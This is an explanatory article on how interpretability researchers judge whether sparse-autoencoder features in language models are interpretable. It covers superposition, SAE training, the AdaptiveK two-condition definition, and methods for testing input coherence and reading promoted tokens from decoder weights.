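# What makes a language model feature interpretable: coherent inputs, coherent output words, and the meaning of "monosemantic"

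## Features and the two conditions for calling them interpretable

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. In language models, they split the model's internal activity into smaller units, called features, and try to find out what each one stands for. A feature might stand for Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge, or errors in computer code. Researchers call a feature interpretable when they can easily tell what it stands for, but the exact criteria vary from paper to paper. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) explicitly defines a feature as interpretable if it both activates on inputs that share a concept and pushes the model towards a semantically consistent set of output words.

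### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Almost every large language model is a transformer, and the description here follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position that has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher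 a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a block of neurons (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and puts it through a simple non-linear function. In the simplest case this is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation at that token.

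### Superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, which makes them natural candidates for features, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer, 512-neuron transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic. A feature that stands for one concept is monosemantic, though researchers disagree about how to tell. Individual entries of the residual stream are no better as candidates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect any single entry to mean anything.

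The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that mixes many neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that if there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each feature. It is harder to explain how the model can separate the features again.

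The same paper gives the example of three colours represented in two dimensions. Their directions are 120° apart, say red at (0, 1), green at (0.87, −0.5) and blue at (−0.87, −0.5). The dot product with the red direction measures how much red is present. It is 1 for pure red and −0.5 for pure green or pure blue. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so any single colour is recovered exactly. If red and green are present together, the reading for red drops to 0.5. This error is called interference, and it results from superposition. The second coordinate, the closest thing here to a neuron, changes for all three colours.

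Interference does little harm if the colours rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, trained small ReLU networks on artificial data, for instance to fit five features into two dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present. The networks stored extra features in superposition when the features were sparse, meaning rarely present. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that neurons become polysemantic because the axes fixed by the architecture need not line up with the directions that training picks.

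Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly when A is present and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training on next-token prediction can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

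### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and only a few are active at once, one can search for a set of directions with exactly that property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. It takes a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from inside the language model and rebuilds it from a few features out of a large stock. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use, the encoder computes the activation of feature $i$ as

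$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

and the decoder adds up the active features to get the reconstruction

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i .$$

Each feature therefore has two vectors, an encoder direction $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ and a decoder direction $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$. The feature activates ($f_i > 0$) only if the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with the encoder direction, plus the bias, is positive. When it activates, it adds the decoder direction scaled by $f_i$. The definition's input condition concerns the encoder direction, and its output condition concerns the decoder direction.

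Training minimises, on average over many vectors $\mathbf{x}$,

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some later designs, known as TopK, get sparsity more directly by keeping only the $k$ largest activations. Bricken and colleagues used their main SAE to find 4,096 features in 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues scaled up to about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of early 2024, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

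These equations allow a feature's two directions to differ. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same vector for both, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be the same or nearly the same. Templeton and colleagues train two separate matrices, as do Yao and colleagues. The loss also does not include the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues note that an SAE feature could in theory capture a pattern in the training text that doesn't affect what the network does. For the same reason, a feature's effect on the next-token prediction is independent evidence about the feature, since training did not optimize for that effect.

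### The definition

Yao and colleagues came to their definition by way of a new SAE design. AdaptiveK lets the number of active features rise and fall with the text, within limits of 20 and 320, and uses a linear probe (a regression fitted to the model's internal vectors) to estimate how complex the text is. Most of the paper is about how well this reconstructs the vectors. To argue that the features also mean something to people, the authors first say what an interpretable feature is. It has to satisfy both of these:

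- *input-based semantic coherence*: "it activates on inputs sharing clear conceptual relationships";
- *output-based human comprehensibility*: "it influences semantically consistent vocabulary prediction".

The two conditions are joined by "and", so a feature must meet both to count as interpretable. Neither condition has a threshold. The definition doesn't specify how many inputs to inspect, how related they must be, or who judges. Read literally, it also doesn't require the inputs to be related to the output words. A feature that activated on chemistry and promoted the names of the months would qualify, though few people would claim to understand it. The sentence that introduces the conditions mentions concepts "consistently identified across different contexts", which suggests one concept per feature, but neither condition requires this.

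Researchers use top-activating examples to show that a feature's inputs share a concept. They run a text collection through the model, record the feature's activation, and keep the passages with the highest values. Yao and colleagues print a single passage, from a biomedical abstract about magnetic resonance spectroscopy after exercise. They highlight it twice, once for AdaptiveK and once for a TopK SAE that keeps 80 features active, both trained on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. AdaptiveK's highlights fall on terms such as "resonance spectroscopy", "ppm" and "acetylcarnitine". The TopK SAE's highlights also fall on "been", "groups", "generated" and "aimed", which Yao and colleagues describe as semantically weak function words, although at least "groups" is part of a chemical term here, "acetyl groups". The figure doesn't identify a feature, and the discussion compares the two SAEs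 as wholes. Even for an identified feature, one passage would not be enough, because showing that its inputs share a concept requires comparing several.

On the output side the authors multiply a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They list the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens for each of four features, two in Gemma-2-9B and two in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. These are some of them:

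| Feature | Promoted tokens (score) | Suppressed tokens (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 5637 | getTitle (0.38), Title (0.36), TITLE (0.35), Titel (0.32) | Ken (−0.21), Cat (−0.21), shepherds (−0.20) |
| Gemma 2370 | abstract (0.33), ABSTRACT (0.29), abstracto (0.29) | shoot (−0.18), collaborators (−0.17) |
| Llama 2865 | micro (0.62), Macro (0.41), microscopic (0.40), minuscule (0.39), Milo (0.39) | unsafe (−0.32), erratic (−0.31), eruption (−0.31) |
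| Llama 8949 | expansion (0.32), expand (0.30), expanding (0.29) | LookAnd (−0.21), UserScript (−0.20) |

The "title" list is clearly semantically consistent, even though it includes different capitalisations, plural forms, a programming identifier and a German word. The list for feature 2865 is a little less consistent, since "Macro" is the opposite of "micro" and "Milo" resembles "micro" mainly in spelling. Most readers would probably still accept it, but settling the question would have required a threshold. The suppressed tokens show no theme in any of the four cases. The paper notes that those of the "title" feature are unrelated nouns but doesn't count this against the feature, so in practice its output condition applies only to promoted words.

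The paper doesn't show which inputs activate any of the four features, and it doesn't give a feature number for the biomedical passage. It therefore never shows a single feature meeting both conditions. The appendices don't either, because they score whole SAEs on benchmarks. Feature 5637 may well activate on headings and title fields, but the paper doesn't show whether it does.

### Where the pairing comes from

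Earlier papers had already run both checks on a single feature. In their case studies, Cunningham and colleagues analyze a feature's inputs and outputs separately, and also trace which features in earlier layers cause it to activate. Their main example is feature 556, from the residual stream of a small language model. It activates mostly on apostrophes, and weakly on other punctuation. Ablating the feature, which means subtracting it from the residual stream, lowers the logit of the token "s" the most. This token follows the apostrophe in possessives and in "let's". The feature's inputs and outputs are clearly related, but a rule that required them to be the same words would exclude it.

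In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues turned the two checks into requirements. They wrote that for a set of features to be useful, people should be able to interpret both the conditions under which each feature is active and its downstream effects, and the two interpretations should be consistent. The 2025 definition leaves out this consistency requirement. Their Arabic-script feature meets all three requirements reasonably well. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The tokens it promotes most are Arabic characters and the fragments that the model combines to form them.

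Templeton and colleagues applied the two conditions to a commercial model in May 2024, in a paper that did not reach the preprint server arXiv until May 2026. For each feature they try to establish "specificity", meaning that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and "influence on behavior", meaning that changing the activation has a relevant effect. The strongest activations of their best-known feature are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They had already interpreted the feature from its inputs alone, so this experiment could have proved them wrong. The test is also stricter than Yao and colleagues' later definition, because it is based on the text the model goes on to write, while that definition requires only a list of favoured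 tokens.

Yao and colleagues say that their definition follows established research, and one of the works they cite is Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, which Du co-wrote. The survey describes input-based and output-based explanation as two ways to find words or passages that convey what a feature's vector means. It reports recent findings that output-based explanations are more promising for understanding the text a model generates. The methods come from the survey, but Yao and colleagues themselves added the requirement that a feature satisfy both.

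### The feature, its description and the autoencoder

The survey's chapter on evaluation includes an input test and an output test, but both test a feature description, the short text that a person or a language model writes to say what a feature stands for. The input test checks whether the description picks out texts that activate the feature, and the output test checks whether it captures how the feature affects generated text. A description can be right or wrong whether or not the feature is coherent.

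The "interpretability score" that Cunningham and colleagues report measures how well a description predicts a feature's activations, not whether the feature responds to a single concept. GPT-4 writes the description from passages that activate the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Of the five example features in the paper, the highest score, 0.57, belongs to one that GPT-4 describes as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. These hardly amount to one concept. The lowest score, −0.11, belongs to a feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object". That score shows only that the description fails to predict the feature's activations. The feature may still respond to something definite that GPT-4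 missed, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that language models sometimes struggle to spot patterns that depend on the next or previous token.

The quality of the SAE as a whole is a separate question from whether an individual feature is interpretable. The standard measures are how accurately the SAE rebuilds the model's vectors and how few features it needs to do so, and the main results for AdaptiveK are of this kind. Templeton and colleagues call the training loss only a proxy for interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, but abandoned their first candidate, a measure of total information, because it did not generally match how interpretable the features looked to them. An SAE with many unused features can also contain an excellent one. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from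 the largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, in which about 65% of the 34 million features never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

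## Testing whether a feature's activating inputs belong together

To check the input criterion, researchers collect passages that activate a feature and have a person or a language model judge what those passages share. The result depends a good deal on which passages the judge sees and how the researchers score the judgement.

### Choosing the passages

Most features are inactive on nearly every token, so finding examples of their activating inputs takes a lot of text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran two million tokens through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They saved each token that activated a feature as a snippet, along with the ten tokens before it and the ten after it. For each feature, they collected the ten snippets with the highest activations and sampled five more, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.

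Many studies, including some earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, have looked only at top-activating examples. Bricken and colleagues think this was a weakness, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at the top of their activation range but respond to a mix of inputs lower down. For their 2023 study, they divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activation into eleven intervals of equal width and sampled from each. A July 2024 study by EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source language models and tools, instead used deciles, which are ten groups with equal numbers of activating examples. Weak activations usually outnumber strong ones, so deciles give the judge more weak examples than equal intervals do.

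The choice of examples also affects the description. When EleutherAI showed a language model only the top-activating examples of a GPT-2 feature, the model tended to write a description too narrow for the rest of the feature's activation range. Descriptions written from examples sampled evenly across that range were more accurate at low activations.

### Comparing a description with a feature

The test of a candidate description compares the passages that activate the feature with the passages that fit the description. Suppose a feature is active on 40 of 100 passages, its description fits 50, and 36 passages are in both sets.

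| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Description doesn't fit | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The description's precision is the share of fitting passages that activate the feature, 36/50 = 0.72. Its recall is the share of activating passages that it fits, 36/40 = 0.90. The description misses only 4 activating passages, but it also fits 14 passages that don't activate the feature.

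The same two fractions can be read as properties of the feature, and the literature switches between the two readings. Bricken and colleagues call a feature specific if the concept is usually present when the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is usually active when the concept is present. In the example, specificity is 36/40 and sensitivity is 36/50. The feature's specificity is therefore the description's recall, and its sensitivity is the description's precision. (In statistics, "specificity" normally means the share of negative cases correctly rejected. For the feature as a detector of the concept, that would be 46/50 here.)

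Yao and colleagues' input condition requires the inputs that activate a feature to be related, but it doesn't require all related inputs to activate the feature, so it concerns only specificity. Bricken and colleagues also put specificity first, since a feature that activates only in one rare kind of text can't be polysemantic in the usual way, no matter how much of that text it misses. But if a feature misses half of the texts about its supposed concept, its description is wrong about those texts, and nobody can safely use the feature to detect the concept.

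### Concepts that a program can recognise

A few concepts are simple enough for a program to do the judging. For these, Bricken and colleagues score each string $s$ by a log-likelihood ratio,

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)},$$

where the numerator is the string's probability within, say, Arabic-script text and the denominator is its probability in the whole collection. A token that is equally common in both gets a score of 0. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a token that occurs nowhere else is 1/0.0013 ≈ 770 times as probable there as in the collection as a whole, and its score is about 6.6 (using natural logarithms).

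Sorting the Arabic-script feature's activations by strength gives a measure of specificity. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens with activations above 5, but only 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active. To measure specificity and sensitivity together, Bricken and colleagues correlated the feature's activation with the program's score over 40 million tokens and got 0.74. A second Arabic-script feature explains some of the gaps. In the random examples they inspected, it was active on all five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where the first feature was inactive.

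An inaccurate program can also lower the correlation. Bricken and colleagues' feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, has a correlation of only 0.38. They think the main reason is that the program also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. They also looked at examples where the program disagreed with a DNA feature, which has a correlation of 0.8. In all but two, the feature correctly indicated a DNA sequence that the program missed because it contained spaces or punctuation, and the program allowed only the letters A, T, C and G.

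This is the most objective of the input tests, but it applies to very few features because it requires a program that can identify the concept. Bricken and colleagues chose features that were easy to analyze, and they mention text about fantasy games as a concept for which they couldn't easily have written a program. Templeton and colleagues stopped using the method when they moved on to more abstract features, for which such programs were also hard to write.

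### Ratings by people and by Claude

For everything else, someone has to read the passages. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no measure more than human judgement. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which intervals came from features and which from neurons. The median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

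That is a large difference, but it comes from a single rater, who was also an author. The rubric gives points for confidence, consistent activations, specificity, and output words that fit the explanation, so a score of 12 doesn't measure inputs alone. A feature with slightly inconsistent inputs could regain some of the lost points if the words it promotes fit the explanation well.

Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, do the reading. For each passage it compared the feature's description with the highlighted text that had activated the feature, and gave a score from 0 to 3:

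| Score | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text around it |
| 3 | cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Templeton and colleagues had Claude score about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, using a rubric for how well each passage matched the feature's description. They checked some of the scores by hand. The passages with strong activations all matched the descriptions well, but the four features were hand-picked for having simple interpretations, so the result can't be generalized to the millions of other features. The researchers also used the rubric to compare randomly chosen features with randomly chosen neurons, and the features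 were significantly more specific.

Claude only saw passages on which the feature was active, so the scores don't measure sensitivity. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that sensitivity was much harder to measure, partly because it is difficult to produce text about a concept without bias. Its basic check used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language tested. This is encouraging, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence about the bridge is a very easy case.

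### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring for neurons in 2023. A language model uses only a description of the neuron to predict its activation at every token. Cunningham and colleagues' "interpretability score" is based on this method.

The result depends on the choice of test passages. According to Bricken and colleagues, the original method mixed top-activating passages with random ones. A sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so the predictor can score well just by distinguishing large activations from zero. In their version, Claude predicted each feature's activation on every token of 60 nine-token examples, half of them drawn from across the feature's activation range. They also used a rank correlation, which rewards getting the order of the activations right. Features still scored significantly higher than neurons.

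Simulation scoring is expensive because it requires predicting a number for every token. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features this way would cost about $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at July 2024 prices, compared with about $2,540 for its alternative, detection scoring. In detection scoring, the judge, a language model, only decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. EleutherAI uses 50 activating passages for each feature, five from each decile, and 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive. The judge reads the description and five passages at a time, and picks the passages it predicts will activate the feature. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages accepted and the share of inactive passages rejected. In the example with 100 passages, it would be (36/40 + 46/60)/2 ≈ 0.83.

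A judge can pass a detection test for the wrong reason, for instance by recognising the topic of a passage when the feature responds to one word in it. EleutherAI therefore added a second task called fuzzing, in which some tokens are highlighted and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activated the feature. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlates at 0.61 with the simulation score. That is reasonable agreement, but the two methods will still rank many features differently. Fuzzing also worked less well than EleutherAI had hoped. Judges largely failed to spot the wrong highlights, even though EleutherAI had placed them at random.

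### Why vague descriptions score well

EleutherAI illustrates the problem with a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. In a detection test, all 50 activating passages contain "stop" and the 20 random passages probably don't, so the broad description would probably get a perfect score. Only a passage like "the bus will stop here" could expose the error, and a random sample is unlikely to include one. The narrow description loses points for every passage with "won't". Simulation has the same bias, since a predictor that marks every "stop" still gets a high correlation.

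The bias gets worse as features get rarer. In the example with 100 passages, the description also fits 14 of the 60 inactive passages, or 23%. Suppose the feature were active on only one passage in a thousand and these rates stayed the same. Out of a million passages, the description would fit 900 of the 1,000 that activate the feature and about 233,000 that do not. Recall would still be 0.90 and balanced accuracy 0.83, but precision would fall from 0.72 to 0.004, so the feature would be inactive on nearly all the passages that fit the description.

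One remedy is to choose harder counterexamples. EleutherAI tried to find them using features with similar decoder directions, but kept the results in an appendix because the approach didn't properly account for features that are active together. It also tried generation scoring, in which a language model writes ten passages from the description and the score is the number that activate the feature. This penalises broad descriptions, because a model asked to write sentences with "stop" will produce many without "don't" or "won't". A significant fraction of the 300 descriptions EleutherAI tested failed to produce activating sentences, though the writing model may have caused some of these failures. Generation scoring also doesn't penalise descriptions for being too narrow, so the narrow description would get full marks.

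Another approach is to make the descriptions themselves more exact. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free prose with a small formal language modelled on the search patterns that programmers use. It has three basic elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word (such as "color", "colors" and "coloring"), and a *field* matches anything in a category, so that `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". Elements can follow one another, serve as alternatives, be optional, or apply only in a given context. In this notation the "stop" feature would be

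`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

which leaves no doubt about whether "please stop" should count.

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two standard methods of generating prose descriptions. On the automated tests, semantic regexes scored about as well as the first prose method and significantly better than the second on several measures. They were also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, against 139 and 55 for the two prose methods. When the researchers repeatedly generated descriptions from different samples of the same feature's activating passages, the semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the first prose method and 12.2% for the second.

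A user study also tested whether people understood the two kinds of description, semantic regexes and prose. Each of 24 AI experts read descriptions of GPT-2 features and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Each description's score was the gap in activation between the best phrase and the near miss. Semantic regexes did as well as prose or better on 9 of the 12 features. One prose description of a feature for "expected to" added that the phrase is used to indicate anticipation. This misled a participant into offering a sentence about the phrase's meaning as a near miss, and the sentence activated the feature strongly. Short patterns can omit too much, however. The semantic regex `[:field days of the week:]` led people to write single words such as "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to weekdays within full sentences.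 The study was small and used only features for which both kinds of description were accurate.

A feature can have an exact description and still be incoherent. Boggust and colleagues give the example `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, for a feature that responds to clothing and to the name Ernest. This pattern could score very well in a detection test, but the feature fails the input criterion. The notation does at least show the two alternatives separately, whereas a prose description might have blurred them.

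### Strong and weak activations

Whichever method they use, researchers usually find that the inputs that activate a feature strongly fit a single concept better than those that activate it weakly. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Their transit infrastructure feature activates strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, but also weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

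They suggest several explanations. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. If so, the weak activations are meaningful, and other landmarks belong to the feature to a lesser degree. But the SAE might also have learned a slightly wrong direction, the feature might be picking up interference from other features in superposition, or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activations. The data don't show which explanation is right, and it may differ from feature to feature.

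Both Anthropic papers argue that this matters less than it seems, because large activations have the largest effect on the model's output. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the logits is nearly proportional to its activation. When they weighted the Arabic-script feature's tokens by activation, most of the total came from Arabic text. They have no conclusive argument that this reasoning holds for larger models. Templeton and colleagues add that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. It seems reasonable to call a feature coherent based on its larger activations, as long as the claim is limited to them. Anyone who treats every non-zero activation as a sign of the concept, for example when searching for texts, will get many false positives.

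### Other text collections

The passages found to activate a feature also depend on the text collection searched. The polysemantic neuron described earlier, which responds to Korean text among other things, would seem to have fewer meanings in a collection without Korean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They found that neurons that appeared to encode one simple concept in one text collection appeared to encode something else in another. They attributed this partly to common text collections covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

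Bricken and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that an interpretation should make sense on a diverse dataset, which may include artificial examples written to test it. Templeton and colleagues wrote such examples by hand for a feature that was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. From this example alone, it could have been a feature for spelling mistakes, but it stayed inactive when they put the same misspelling into English prose. It was active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, where nothing is misspelt. They concluded that the feature represents many kinds of coding error, but didn't claim that it covers all of them. More top-activating examples from the same collection might not have separated these hypotheses nearly as quickly.

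### Newly written examples

Tian and colleagues turned this kind of check into an automatic test of sensitivity. They show a feature's fifteen snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and have it write ten similar texts. If the snippets are about watermelons, the new texts should be too. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new texts that activate it. They leave out the feature's description because a bad one could lower the score. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because such descriptions are sometimes too general, which fits the bias described above.

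They tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. These 82 features look excellent judged by their activating examples, but they mostly fail to respond to new text of the same kind.

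Tian and colleagues tested whether the generated texts had failed because GPT-4.1-mini misunderstood the examples. They showed human raters 62 texts that had failed to activate their intended features, mixed with genuine activating texts and texts written for other features, without saying which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. The failures therefore come mostly from the features, not from GPT-4.1-mini. Some of these features may still follow a narrower rule that neither the language model nor the raters noticed. Those features would be coherent, but people would be wrong about what they stand for.

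The 6% figure probably doesn't carry over to SAE features in general. Tian and colleagues left out features that activated too few times in two million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when their example texts were cut down to snippets. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features remained, and they acknowledge that this filtering may favour simple features. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, across seven SAE designs. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" activates in place of a general one such as "math" on some inputs.

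### Random transformers

Even a feature with coherent inputs may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on random-weight versions of the open Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before training. As a control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

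The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write the descriptions, and scored them mainly by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. The lower scores fit an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and Bricken and colleagues couldn't make sense of the others.

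A random transformer can produce interpretable features because its input is still ordinary text. It turns the word "file" into the same embedding each time, and traces of this vector survive in the later layers. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the input is a mixture of a few active features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists the activations, mostly zero, and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

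$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The same few features are active as before, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make inputs look sparser than they are. They leave open which effect explains their results.

A feature for the word "file" satisfies the input criterion perfectly and scores well because it is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens in its top examples. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features there are more abstract. In the randomised models, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. The SAEs therefore found different things in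 trained and randomised models, but the average interpretability score did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version, the encoder directions are random and fixed, so training can only adjust the threshold at which each feature activates and the vector it then adds. In the version that came closest to normal SAEs, the decoder directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which lets them turn by up to 37°. A direction that turns this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles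 to its starting point, whereas two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This SAE can therefore learn a good deal about the model, so its high score is weaker evidence against the interpretability test than Heap and colleagues' result, in which the language model itself had learned nothing.

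## Reading from the weights which words a feature promotes

Testing whether a feature's inputs belong together takes a lot of text and a judge to read it. Vocabulary projection, which Yao and colleagues used for their lists of promoted and suppressed tokens, is a shortcut for testing the output criterion. It uses only the feature's vector and the unembedding matrix, so it doesn't require running the model.

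### From a vector to a list of words

Suppose a feature with decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ has activation $f$ at some token, and $\mathbf{x}$ is everything else in the residual stream there. The feature adds $f\mathbf{v}$ to the stream. If the model then went straight to its unembedding matrix $W_U$, the logits would be

$$W_U(\mathbf{x} + f\mathbf{v}) = W_U\mathbf{x} + f\,W_U\mathbf{v}.$$

The last term is the feature's contribution. The scores in $W_U\mathbf{v}$ don't depend on the text, and the activation only scales them. Sorting the vocabulary by these scores therefore gives one list per feature, with the promoted tokens at the top and the suppressed ones at the bottom.

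For example, a model might have a two-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of four tokens, and a feature with $\mathbf{v} = (2, 1)$ and an activation of 1. Each token's score is the dot product of $\mathbf{v}$ with the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The last column shows each token's probability after the feature becomes active, assuming all four tokens started at 25%.

| Token | Token vector | Score | New probability |
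|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (1, 0.5) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 52% |
| frozen | (0.9, 0.4) | 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2 | 39% |
| the | (0, 0.1) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 5% |
| tax | (−0.5, 1) | 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 0 | 4% |

The model converts logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of those exponentials. "The" has a positive score but still loses most of its probability, because "ice" and "frozen" have much higher scores. Only the differences between scores matter, so the list is best read as a ranking.

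Real models also normalise the stream just before the unembedding, and the usual formula for the scores includes this step:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}).$$

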